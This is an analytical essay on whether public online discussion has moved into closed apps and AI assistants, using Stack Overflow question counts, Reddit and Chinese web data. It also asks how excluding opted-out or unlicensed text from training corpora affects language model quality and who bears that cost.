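Commentators often argue that conversation has drifted from public websites into group chats and apps, so crawlers collect a shrinking share of what people write. The argument has four premises:

1. Public discussion on sites that crawlers can reach has fallen.
2. Discussion on closed platforms has risen.
3. The closed platforms took over what the open sites lost.
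4. Crawlers would have captured the text if it had stayed public.

All four would hold for the knitting-machine forum if CCBot had been fetching its threads until the members moved to a WhatsApp group. The forum would be just as quiet if the members had lost interest in knitting machines or started asking ChatGPT about jammed carriages, but then crawlers wouldn't be missing any conversation between members.

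### Stack Overflow's decline

The best records come from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
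| September 2026 | 969 |

By 24 October 2026, users had asked 808 more questions, a pace of about 1,040 for the full month. The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper than these counts show.

Counts for single months are less certain. Sources give three different counts for July 2026: 1,442 in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), 1,304 in Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), and 1,175 in Cornelißen. PPC Land reported a 34% rebound from June, but Cornelißen's figures show no rebound because the June count is much higher than PPC Land's. Later deletions can explain why Cornelißen's July count is lower than PPC Land's but not why the June count is higher, so the queries may have differed in some other way.

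Monthly questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by 47% when ChatGPT came out. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates a slow, steady decline from about June 2020 and attributes it to moderation that made it hard for newcomers to keep a question open. A site that closes repeated questions will also run short of easy new ones, even if its readers are satisfied.

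To isolate ChatGPT's effect, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. These were its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and forums for mathematics, at which ChatGPT was still poor. If programmers everywhere had tired of such sites, the comparison sites would have declined too. In the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, the researchers estimated that Stack Overflow's activity fell by 25% relative to the other sites within six months. The remaining posts got about the same votes as before, so the decline wasn't limited to the worst questions.

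The estimate is probably too low, since some people on the comparison sites also used ChatGPT. It also can't be extended to the present, because China had 602 million users of generative AI by December 2025, according to the news site Huanqiu, so its programming forums are no longer a comparison group unaffected by AI. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the later fall, from tens of thousands of questions a month to under a thousand, is due to AI.

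Other studies also found declines. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) reports 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, but it has no comparison group, so the figure includes any decline that was already under way. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% in the months after the release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,670 a month. That gain had disappeared by September 2026, when the entire site received fewer questions than that.

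A similar problem affects the conclusion of *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) that complex knowledge persists while easy knowledge erodes. Han, Kim and colleagues used an AI model to grade 54,600 questions by difficulty, focusing on Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But the total number of questions collapsed over the same period. If these shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell by about 86%, from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, and basic ones fell by more than 99%, from about 37,000 to fewer than 300.

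The people who can answer questions may be leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026).

A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (2026) replies that such accounts confuse a change in how people access knowledge with its disappearance. This is a fair point about the more than 24 million questions the site has accumulated, but it doesn't apply to a fault in software released last month, which perhaps nobody has described in public.

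### Forums, Reddit and newer public networks

There seem to be no comparable counts for independent forums like the knitting site, only stories about particular forums that closed or went quiet. The falling number of hosts in Common Crawl can't replace such counts. Visokay and colleagues note that Common Crawl changed its crawling policy in recent years to combat link spam, which made the number of domains in its link graph vary considerably.

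Reddit is the main evidence against a general decline. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit. Reddit had about 17 billion posts and comments at the end of 2023, according to its prospectus, and now has more than 27 billion, so more than a third were written after 2023. Bots wrote some of them. The developer Pieter Levels, quoted by Huxiu, complains that promotional bots have taken over Reddit, though he gives no count.

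Crawlers that obey Reddit's ban don't collect its discussions, even as the site grows. An open corpus can therefore lose a growing public discussion even if all the participants stay on Reddit. Anyone who judges public conversation from Common Crawl will mistake this loss for a decline in discussion.

Newsletters and federated networks have also added public text. Substack, which hosts newsletters, announced in March 2025 that it had 5 million paid subscriptions. Its free posts are ordinary web pages, though each is mostly one author's writing rather than a discussion. In a federated network such as Mastodon, independently run servers exchange posts. Many of these posts are public, but Mastodon's standard web interface loads them by script, so a crawler that doesn't run scripts misses most of a conversation. There is no good count of how much text newsletters or federated networks have added.

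If "public" means that people can read the text, the first premise is therefore true of Stack Overflow but false of Reddit. For small forums, the evidence for it is anecdotal.

### More users, but an unknown amount of text

The closed platforms have certainly grown. Their owners have announced these numbers of monthly users:

| Service | 2020 or early 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2 billion | 3 billion |
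| WeChat | 1.2 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Telegram | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Discord | 100 million | 200 million |

Monthly user counts for messaging apps don't measure how much discussion has left the open web. They include anyone who opened the app at least once that month, even just to read a delivery notice. Someone who joins a fifth group chat may write much more without changing the count. The counts also don't distinguish messages that resemble forum posts from messages about household errands. If new WhatsApp users previously sent text messages, their switch takes nothing from the public web.

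Aquino and colleagues collected 2.05 billion Discord messages from about a tenth of the listed servers. If those servers are typical, the listed servers alone would hold about 20 billion messages, the same order of magnitude as Reddit's total. Chat messages tend to be short, so Discord's word count could be much smaller than Reddit's. Discord opened in 2015, so none of these messages are older than that.

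People therefore very likely write more on closed platforms now than they did ten years ago. The size of the increase is unknown because the companies publish user numbers but not what users write.

### Where the questions went

A programmer who no longer posts on Stack Overflow may be asking questions in a closed group, asking an AI assistant, or not asking at all, and each of these affects training data differently.

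Evidence for a move into closed groups is mostly anecdotal. Software projects have opened Discord servers for support, and people have built tools to republish such channels on the web because the answers were hard to find. Discord also grew during the years when Stack Overflow was shrinking, but this does not show that users moved from one to the other. Showing that would require following the same people across both services, or at least asking them where they used to post, and nobody appears to have done this on a large scale.

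AI assistants are a better explanation for the fall after 2022. Han and colleagues found that easy questions on popular topics vanished fastest, and there would be little reason for that if programmers had mainly moved to Discord. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that ChatGPT was a better substitute for Stack Overflow in programming languages with more training data. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers in the company's surveys who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Developers who had abandoned the site were presumably less likely to answer its survey, so the true share may have been higher.

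When someone asks an assistant a question, the AI company has the question, the model's answer and sometimes a reply from the user that the fix worked. The company may be able to train on this text, depending on its terms and the user's settings. But no other person has written an answer. Cornelißen points out that a Stack Overflow thread came with a date and comments from readers, some of whom warned that the solution no longer worked in newer versions. If a knitter asks ChatGPT about a jammed carriage and gets bad advice, a forum member who knows about the sponge bar never sees the exchange.

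In many cases no conversation takes place. Huxiu notes that assistants built into code editors can correct a mistake before the programmer has put it into words, so the programmer never asks about it. Other people find an old answer through a search engine and have no reason to post. Neither case leaves a question and answer in a company's logs or a private group, so there is nothing for a licence or a change of access rules to recover.

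The third premise is thus the weakest for Stack Overflow. AI assistants clearly displaced some of its questions and probably account for most of the later fall in questions. The evidence that closed groups took over a large part of its discussion is anecdotal.

### The Chinese-language web

The argument is strongest for Chinese, because so many Chinese writers and businesses publish inside apps. In the May 2024 essay "The Chinese Internet is Collapsing", the blogger He Jiayan described searching Baidu, China's main search engine, for pages about Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, dated between May 1998 and May 2005. Baidu returned one result, which was actually from 2021. Searches for other famous people gave similar results, and Google and Bing did little better. He Jiayan concluded that more than 99.9999% of the content on most of the popular Chinese sites of that era had disappeared, including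 Tianya and other large forums, campus bulletin boards and a huge number of personal sites.

According to the China Media Project, which translated part of the essay, He Jiayan gave several causes: companies closed old platforms that made no money and had no commercial reason to keep archives, owners abandoned personal sites, and China has no equivalent of the Internet Archive. Commentators outside China considered Communist Party censorship the most important cause. The essay appeared on WeChat and was gone by the next day.

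The searches show that old Chinese pages have become very hard to find, but the percentage doesn't measure how many were deleted. A search engine filters results by the date it has assigned to each page, and the misdated article about Jack Ma shows that these dates are unreliable. A page can also be online without being in the search engine's index.

Official counts of websites provide firmer evidence. *The “Accelerating Collapse” of a country Internet*, a mailing-list post, quotes a New York Times article that put the number of websites in China at 5.3 million in 2017 and 3.9 million in 2023. That is a fall of 26%, although the article describes it as more than a third. Over the same period, the number of Chinese internet users rose from 772 million to about 1.09 billion, so the number of websites per user roughly halved. In December 2024, 1,105 million of China's 1,108 million internet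 users went online by phone, according to CNNIC's *The 55th Statistical Report on China’s Internet Development*. This makes publishing in apps more likely but doesn't prove it, because phones also have browsers.

By 2015, writers were publishing inside WeChat through its public accounts. Citizen Lab's *Politics, Rumors, and Ambiguity* (2015) found that censorship of political information from unofficial sources was prevalent on these accounts. Some of this writing would probably have appeared on blogs or news portals if WeChat hadn't existed, which makes substitution more plausible here than for Stack Overflow. But there is no count of the articles on WeChat, or of the authors who once had a website.

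AI assistants now compete with both. GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026) summarises an official report that 457 million people in China were using AI to answer questions by the end of 2025. That is about 41% of the country's internet users. Many of them, however, would previously have used a search engine rather than a forum.

Chinese makes up a small share of Common Crawl for its number of speakers. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026), by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, counted the archive's text records by main language and found 45.14% in English and 5.19% in Chinese. Mandarin alone has about 1.18 billion speakers, and English has roughly 1.5 billion. Common Crawl therefore has about seven times as many pages per speaker in English as in Chinese.

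Much of the Chinese text is also junk. Zhang and colleagues sampled the Chinese part of six snapshots and sorted its tokens by subject. In February 2026, 68.72% were adult content. With gambling, video sites and other unwanted material included, the total was 79.52%, up from 38.01% a year earlier. These percentages probably overstate the share of spam in the text as a whole, because they cover only tokens of at least three Chinese characters and most ordinary Chinese words are shorter. The doubling in one year could also reflect which spam sites CCBot happened to visit. Such material made up less than 1% of the more carefully cleaned Chinese corpora in the same study.

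Migration to apps is only one possible reason for the low Chinese share. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. Its link-based ranking may also disadvantage Chinese sites if the rest of the web links to them less. Estimates of the share of websites in Chinese range from 1.3% in the New York Times article to about 10% in *What languages does the web speak?*, by the data company Dataprovider. If the higher figure is right, Chinese is only about half as common in the archive as on the open web, and better crawling could recover some of the missing text.

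There are figures for both the fall in the number of public Chinese sites and the growth of a closed platform. The link between the two is a reasonable inference, and accounts of how much old text has vanished remain anecdotal.

### Whether a crawler would have had the text

Stack Overflow meets the fourth premise well. Han and colleagues note that the builders of early open models such as LLaMA explicitly included training text from Stack Exchange, the network that Stack Overflow belongs to. A question that nobody posts there is very likely missing from later training data.

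Most other conversation was much less likely to be crawled. Any one snapshot might have included a handful of the knitting forum's threads, and perhaps none if the forum's software needed scripts to display them. Before the members had a WhatsApp group, some of them would have telephoned each other or met at a club. To the extent that the group replaced those conversations, it created new written text without taking any from the public web.

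Public pages also disappear. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tested whether just under a million addresses from Common Crawl's 2013 to 2023 snapshots still worked in October 2023. A quarter did not. For 16% of the sample, the page was gone but the site still functioned, and for 9% the entire domain was dead. The study counted a page as dead only if it returned one of nine definite error codes, so a page that loaded with completely different text counted as alive.

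About a fifth of the web pages from 2021 had disappeared after two years. At that rate, 67% of the pages from 2013 would have disappeared after ten years, but only 38% had. Pages that survive their first years evidently tend to last, so a late crawl mainly misses short-lived pages.

Every page in Pew's sample came from Common Crawl's archive, so CCBot had already saved any that later disappeared. Pew's figures therefore describe what a company would miss if it started crawling today, not what Common Crawl has lost. They also leave out pages that disappeared before CCBot visited them, which is the loss that Paris's model estimates.

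Social media posts can disappear before a monthly crawl could capture them. Pew followed nearly 5 million tweets in spring 2023 and found that 18% were no longer publicly visible by mid-June. Half of those were gone within six days. Replies disappeared less often, at 12%. Some tweets vanished because the account had become private, and 6% of all the tweets disappeared and later came back.

More recently, Hugging Face tried to re-download the PDFs that Common Crawl had truncated. Almost half of the downloads failed, though some of those failures were refused requests rather than dead links.

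## What the missing text does to models

Suppose the thread about the jammed carriage never reaches a training corpus. A model trained without it will write English just as well, because millions of other pages teach the same grammar and vocabulary, but it may not know the fix. Missing text could harm a model in four ways:

- Its general ability could fall, so that it reads, reasons and writes worse on every subject.
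- It could lack specialist knowledge, such as how one make of knitting machine works.
- Its knowledge could be out of date, because sites that once supplied text have since banned crawlers.
- It could have a skewed picture of how people speak and what they believe, because some kinds of writer go missing more often than others.

Researchers have tested general ability fairly directly. They have hardly tested the skew at all.

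### Training with and without the sites that opted out

Fan and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data, and called the difference in test scores the data compliance gap. One model was trained on the full FineWeb-Edu, and another on a version that leaves out sites with AI bans and is 8% smaller. For a third, the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4%. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular sites rather than the effect of having less text.

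| Training data | Average on ten general tests | Correct answers about New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without sites that banned AI crawlers | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Without those sites or the news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

The averages are practically equal. The model trained without the banned sites has the higher average only because of Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. On the other nine tests together, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points, but neither that lead nor the gap between the overall averages means much.

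The tests could also have missed a real loss, because such small models do badly whatever they are trained on. Both scored about 20% on a common-sense test with five options per question, no better than guessing. The New York Times questions have four options, so the models' scores of 27–29% were barely above chance and could not fall much when the newspaper was removed. GPT-4o answered 89.8% of the same questions correctly without seeing the articles. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more and might show a larger gap.

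The model trained without the banned sites did worse, however, on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool language models. The researchers suggest that this is because tables are common in scientific and medical text and because newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods, but they didn't test either explanation separately.

Removing the news publishers didn't lower scores on political claims or on facts that change over time, probably in large part because other sites had republished their articles. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a New York Times article, and after the exclusions 0.267% still did. Some of the copies were on personal blogs that don't block any crawlers. The knitting thread has no such copies, so this result doesn't show that leaving it out is harmless.

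### Putting specialist text back

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained without the banned sites and put some of their text back during the last part of its training. They did this separately for ten news sites, nine medical sites and six sites on mathematics and science. Each cell gives the score without the returned text, then the score with it:

| Text put back | Test | 100 billion tokens in all | 1.7 trillion tokens in all |
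|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Biomedical research | 57.4 → 57.0 | 61.4 → 63.0 |
| Medical | Public health and science claims | 41.5 → 42.1 | 44.5 → 46.9 |
| News | Reuters articles | 52.9 → 52.5 | 65.1 → 64.6 |
| News | Facts that change over time | 53.0 → 54.2 | 52.8 → 54.1 |
| Mathematics and science | School and college science | 88.4 → 89.0 | 90.0 → 90.0 |

The researchers treat medicine as the one subject with a consistent gap. Gains of 1.6 and 2.4 points after long training support this view, though the shorter run shows almost no gain. In both runs, news text raised the score on facts that change over time, but medical text raised it just as much in the shorter run, so the gains from news are more likely due to chance.

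The medical sites also supplied more text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites and 1 billion from the news sites. The researchers mixed each set into a corpus of 4.5 trillion tokens in proportion to its size, so news would have made up about 0.02% of the last phase, or some 20 million of its 100 billion tokens. The effect of so little text would be very hard to detect. Medicine may stand out because the researchers added back ten times as much medical text as news, and not because the field depends more on sites that ban crawlers.

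Developers can repair some of the loss with further training. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes further training on curated and synthetic medical data for the Swiss Apertus models, whose developers had excluded sites with AI bans. The smaller model's average on four medical tests rose from 46.5% to 49.8%, but its score on biomedical research questions fell from 74.3% to 71.4%.

### When the missing text has no substitute

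The number of missing tokens is a poor guide to the harm. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes models trained on English and then on Persian. In one version, the researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of a test fact, which eliminated 8.5% of the tokens. On one measure, accuracy under a strict form of this removal was 24.4%, about the same as the original English model's 24.1%. Removing 7.8% of the tokens at random, by contrast, left accuracy almost unchanged.

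Deleting only the sentences that named both halves of a fact lowered accuracy less, to 30.1%. The researchers think the model had pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences. If the knitting forum disappears but a blog discusses sponge bars and jammed carriages in separate paragraphs, a model might still connect the two.

Fan's experiment also can't measure the effect of text that CCBot never collected. All three models learned from pages in Common Crawl's archive, which lacks posts behind a login and the ends of truncated PDFs. A Norwegian study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to measuring such losses. It compared models of 7 billion parameters trained with and without books and newspapers that publishers control. Much of this text came from the National Library of Norway, and some came from behind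 paywalls by agreement with the publishers.

The corpus without publishers' text had 40 billion words and the full corpus had 82 billion, but every main model trained on the same number of tokens. Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve results on 28 Norwegian tasks. The publishers' text may not explain all of that improvement, because the full corpus also had more foreign-language text, which the researchers added to keep the balance between languages fixed. To compare the effects of different kinds of text, the team also trained one model further on each kind separately, and fiction seemed to make it worse.

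*Stacked from One* (2026) reports a related loss in English. Models trained without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books no longer available online, predicted text less well than models trained with it. Long, edited books differ more from ordinary web pages than one news site does from another, which may be why their absence is easier to detect.

Nobody appears to have repeated the paired comparison by Fan and colleagues with a much larger model. *Apertus* describes models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained without banned sites, but there are no matching models trained with those sites. A mistake during work on their successors gives a rough idea of what larger omissions do. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first training run of the smaller model accidentally left out the selected English web text, the mathematics and the code. The model's scores on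 text tests fell and didn't recover, and the team started again. That run also made adjustments to the model twice as large as in the original training, so the missing text was only part of the problem.

### Knowledge that stops at the ban

Bans mostly keep out new pages, but Fan and colleagues removed banned sites from every year of the corpus, which excludes more than bans usually do. A direct test would keep the pages each site published before its ban, drop the later ones, and ask the model about recent events. No such experiment seems to exist. There is good reason to expect an effect, since earlier research cited in *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) found that the age of training data affects performance and that some of the effect remains after later training.

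Old training data is less of a problem for a model that can search the web while answering. It can find this month's price or election result if a page has it and allows automated access. Searching helps less when the missing knowledge is needed to choose the right search. A model whose training data doesn't cover a new type of knitting machine may give advice that applies only to the old type, without searching for the new one.

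### Speech, belief and smaller languages

The evidence for a skewed picture of beliefs is mostly about websites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites research which found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied the text itself and found that strongly partisan sites use the same word in different contexts. For example, "immigrant" occurs with "detention" on the left and "illegal" on the right. More partisan text could teach a model those associations, but the researchers trained no models. Developers also shape political answers after the main training, as the Apertus team did for controversial topics, so a chatbot might not reflect a skew in the corpus.

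Less is known about the effect of missing informal speech. FineWeb-Edu selects educational pages, so the training data for Fan's models contained little casual conversation to remove. Standard tests reward facts and reasoning, so a model could get worse at handling the way teenagers or mechanics talk without scoring lower. Filtering after the crawl can also cause such gaps. Islam and Zaman cite a 2021 audit which found that C4's filters disproportionately excluded text associated with minority identities that Common Crawl had collected.

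Smaller languages seem to lose less to opt-outs, and most of the multilingual text that *Apertus* lost was in the large European languages. Scarcity is a bigger problem for smaller languages. *Apertus* applied a quality filter to only 20 languages because the amount of text drops so quickly after those. Developers working in languages with few pages have to keep low-quality pages that they could discard in English, where plenty remain even after two-thirds are removed.

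When a language has little text, each rights holder also controls a larger share of it. The Norwegian publishers' books and newspapers totaled 26 billion words, or 65% of the size of the rest of the corpus, even though the rest included text in other languages. If a few Norwegian publishers refuse permission, a Norwegian model loses a much larger share of its available text than an English model does when thousands of sites ban GPTBot.

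### Corpora built only from permitted text

Apertus treats a page as permitted unless its site has banned AI crawlers, which is a weaker standard than requiring the site's agreement. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), the report on a Polish-led model, describes a stricter version of this opt-out rule that also excludes sites whose meta tags or terms of service reserve their rights. If a source objects later, the developers remove it from the data for all future versions.

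Requiring an open licence shrinks the supply far more. *The German Commons* (2025) describes an openly licensed German corpus and gives the sizes of two English ones, KL3M and the Open License Corpus. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, gathered Dutch text that no other training corpus contains.

| Corpus | Main content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| KL3M | English, mostly government records | 1.35 trillion |
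| Open License Corpus | English on several subjects | 228 billion |
| German Commons | German | 154 billion |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus, new Dutch part | Dutch | 36 billion |

FineWeb has 18.5 trillion tokens, almost fourteen times as many as the largest of these. A legal rule requiring consent in advance would therefore affect developers much more than today's opt-outs do.

Smaller corpora can still produce useful models. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources as evidence that such text is enough to train good models. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) tested a looser mixture of 211 billion tokens, which adds government websites and synthetic text to licensed sources. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on several corpora, for 300 billion tokens each. Their corpus produced a higher average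 score across ten tests than Common Corpus and a dataset drawn from the Common Pile, and it came close to FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.

The *MixtureVitae* model's average score combines strong results on school and science questions with weaker results on four other tests, where it trailed the models trained on ordinary web text. These include PIQA and HellaSwag, which test predictions about everyday situations. Licensed text includes many patents, court opinions and encyclopaedia articles, but may include few accounts of how people fixed something at home. The corpus also contains large sets of practice problems, including the training questions for a mathematics test on which Nguyen and colleagues report a clear lead. Such material can raise a score without web text, but it doesn't replace the information in that text.

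### Whether exclusions will slow progress

Exclusions would slow AI progress only if developers lose access to the excluded text, the remaining text doesn't contain the same information, better models depend on that information, and nothing else can replace it.

Developers haven't lost access completely, because they can still use old snapshots and buy licences. But old snapshots become less useful every year, since they contain nothing about products released after the ban, and only some developers can afford licences. The assumption that developers have lost access is therefore reasonable for new text and poorer developers, but weak for older text and the richest companies.

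Whether the remaining text contains the missing information depends on the subject. News spreads to other sites within hours, and removing more than a thousand publishers from the training data made no measurable difference to small models. Other sites repeat less of what medical journals and repair forums publish.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, even as more sites banned crawlers, so exclusions at their present level evidently didn't stop progress. It is much harder to say whether they slowed it, because developers also used more computing power and better training methods. The leading models may also have been trained on the excluded text. Their developers don't publish their training data, and they may have bought the text, kept old copies or collected it with crawlers that sites forgot to ban. In that case, the improvement would show how easily companies get around exclusions.

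Even developers who release their models disclose little about where the text came from. Islam and Zaman checked 41 releases, none of them closed, against 24 criteria for transparency about training. Of the 27 that published weights but not the means to reproduce the model, only five adequately described how the developer acquired its data, and none gave a sufficient breakdown by domain. Meta's first Llama report listed its data sources and their proportions, but the later Llama reports they examined have no equivalent list. A low score means that a developer documented too little, and doesn't show whether it respected any site's wishes.

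PDFs add real documents, and two selections from FinePDFs made up about 11% of the text in the main stages of *Apertus 1.5*. Synthetic text can restate known facts more clearly or provide more practice problems, but a model that has never seen the fix for the carriage can't reliably teach it to another model. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) also objects on moral grounds that after one or two generations of synthetic text, nobody can trace the people whose writing made it possible, so an author's refusal can't be applied to it.

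Text isn't always the scarcest resource. Xu and colleagues trained their larger model on half the planned number of tokens because they wanted the computers for their next project. Another trillion tokens of forum posts would have made little difference to a team in that position.

### Who bears the cost

The missing text mainly hurts developers who depend on Common Crawl and publish what they do. A company with its own crawler can negotiate with a site that has banned CCBot, and a platform's owner already has its users' posts. A university group has neither option. It can use old snapshots, but if it applies opt-outs to them retroactively, as the Apertus and Bielik teams do, it gives up text that competitors keep by ignoring those opt-outs.

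How much text a team loses depends on which objections it honours. Terms of service restrict far more text than robots.txt does, so a team that follows Bielik's policy could lose several times as much as the Apertus team did.

Openness also makes developers easier to hold to account, so those who reveal the most are the easiest to blame, even if they have been the most careful. Anyone can check the published Apertus data for a particular newspaper and complain if they find it. Nobody outside a closed company can check its data, so the company risks less by ignoring a publisher's refusal. In the audit by Islam and Zaman, open-source releases met 16 of the 24 criteria on average, while those that published only weights met 5.

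Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail models released only as weights, and mention the growing complexity and cost of development. Missing text may contribute to the gap, but the available experiments don't show how much. On general tests of small models, the measured effect of opt-outs is close to zero, so computing power and staff probably matter more.

Public institutions sometimes have text that companies lack. Norway's National Library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. De la Rosa and colleagues could train models on this material because Norwegian law allows such research and the rights holders consented. They won't release those models, so Norwegian speakers can't use them, but the government plans to use the results in designing a scheme to pay authors.
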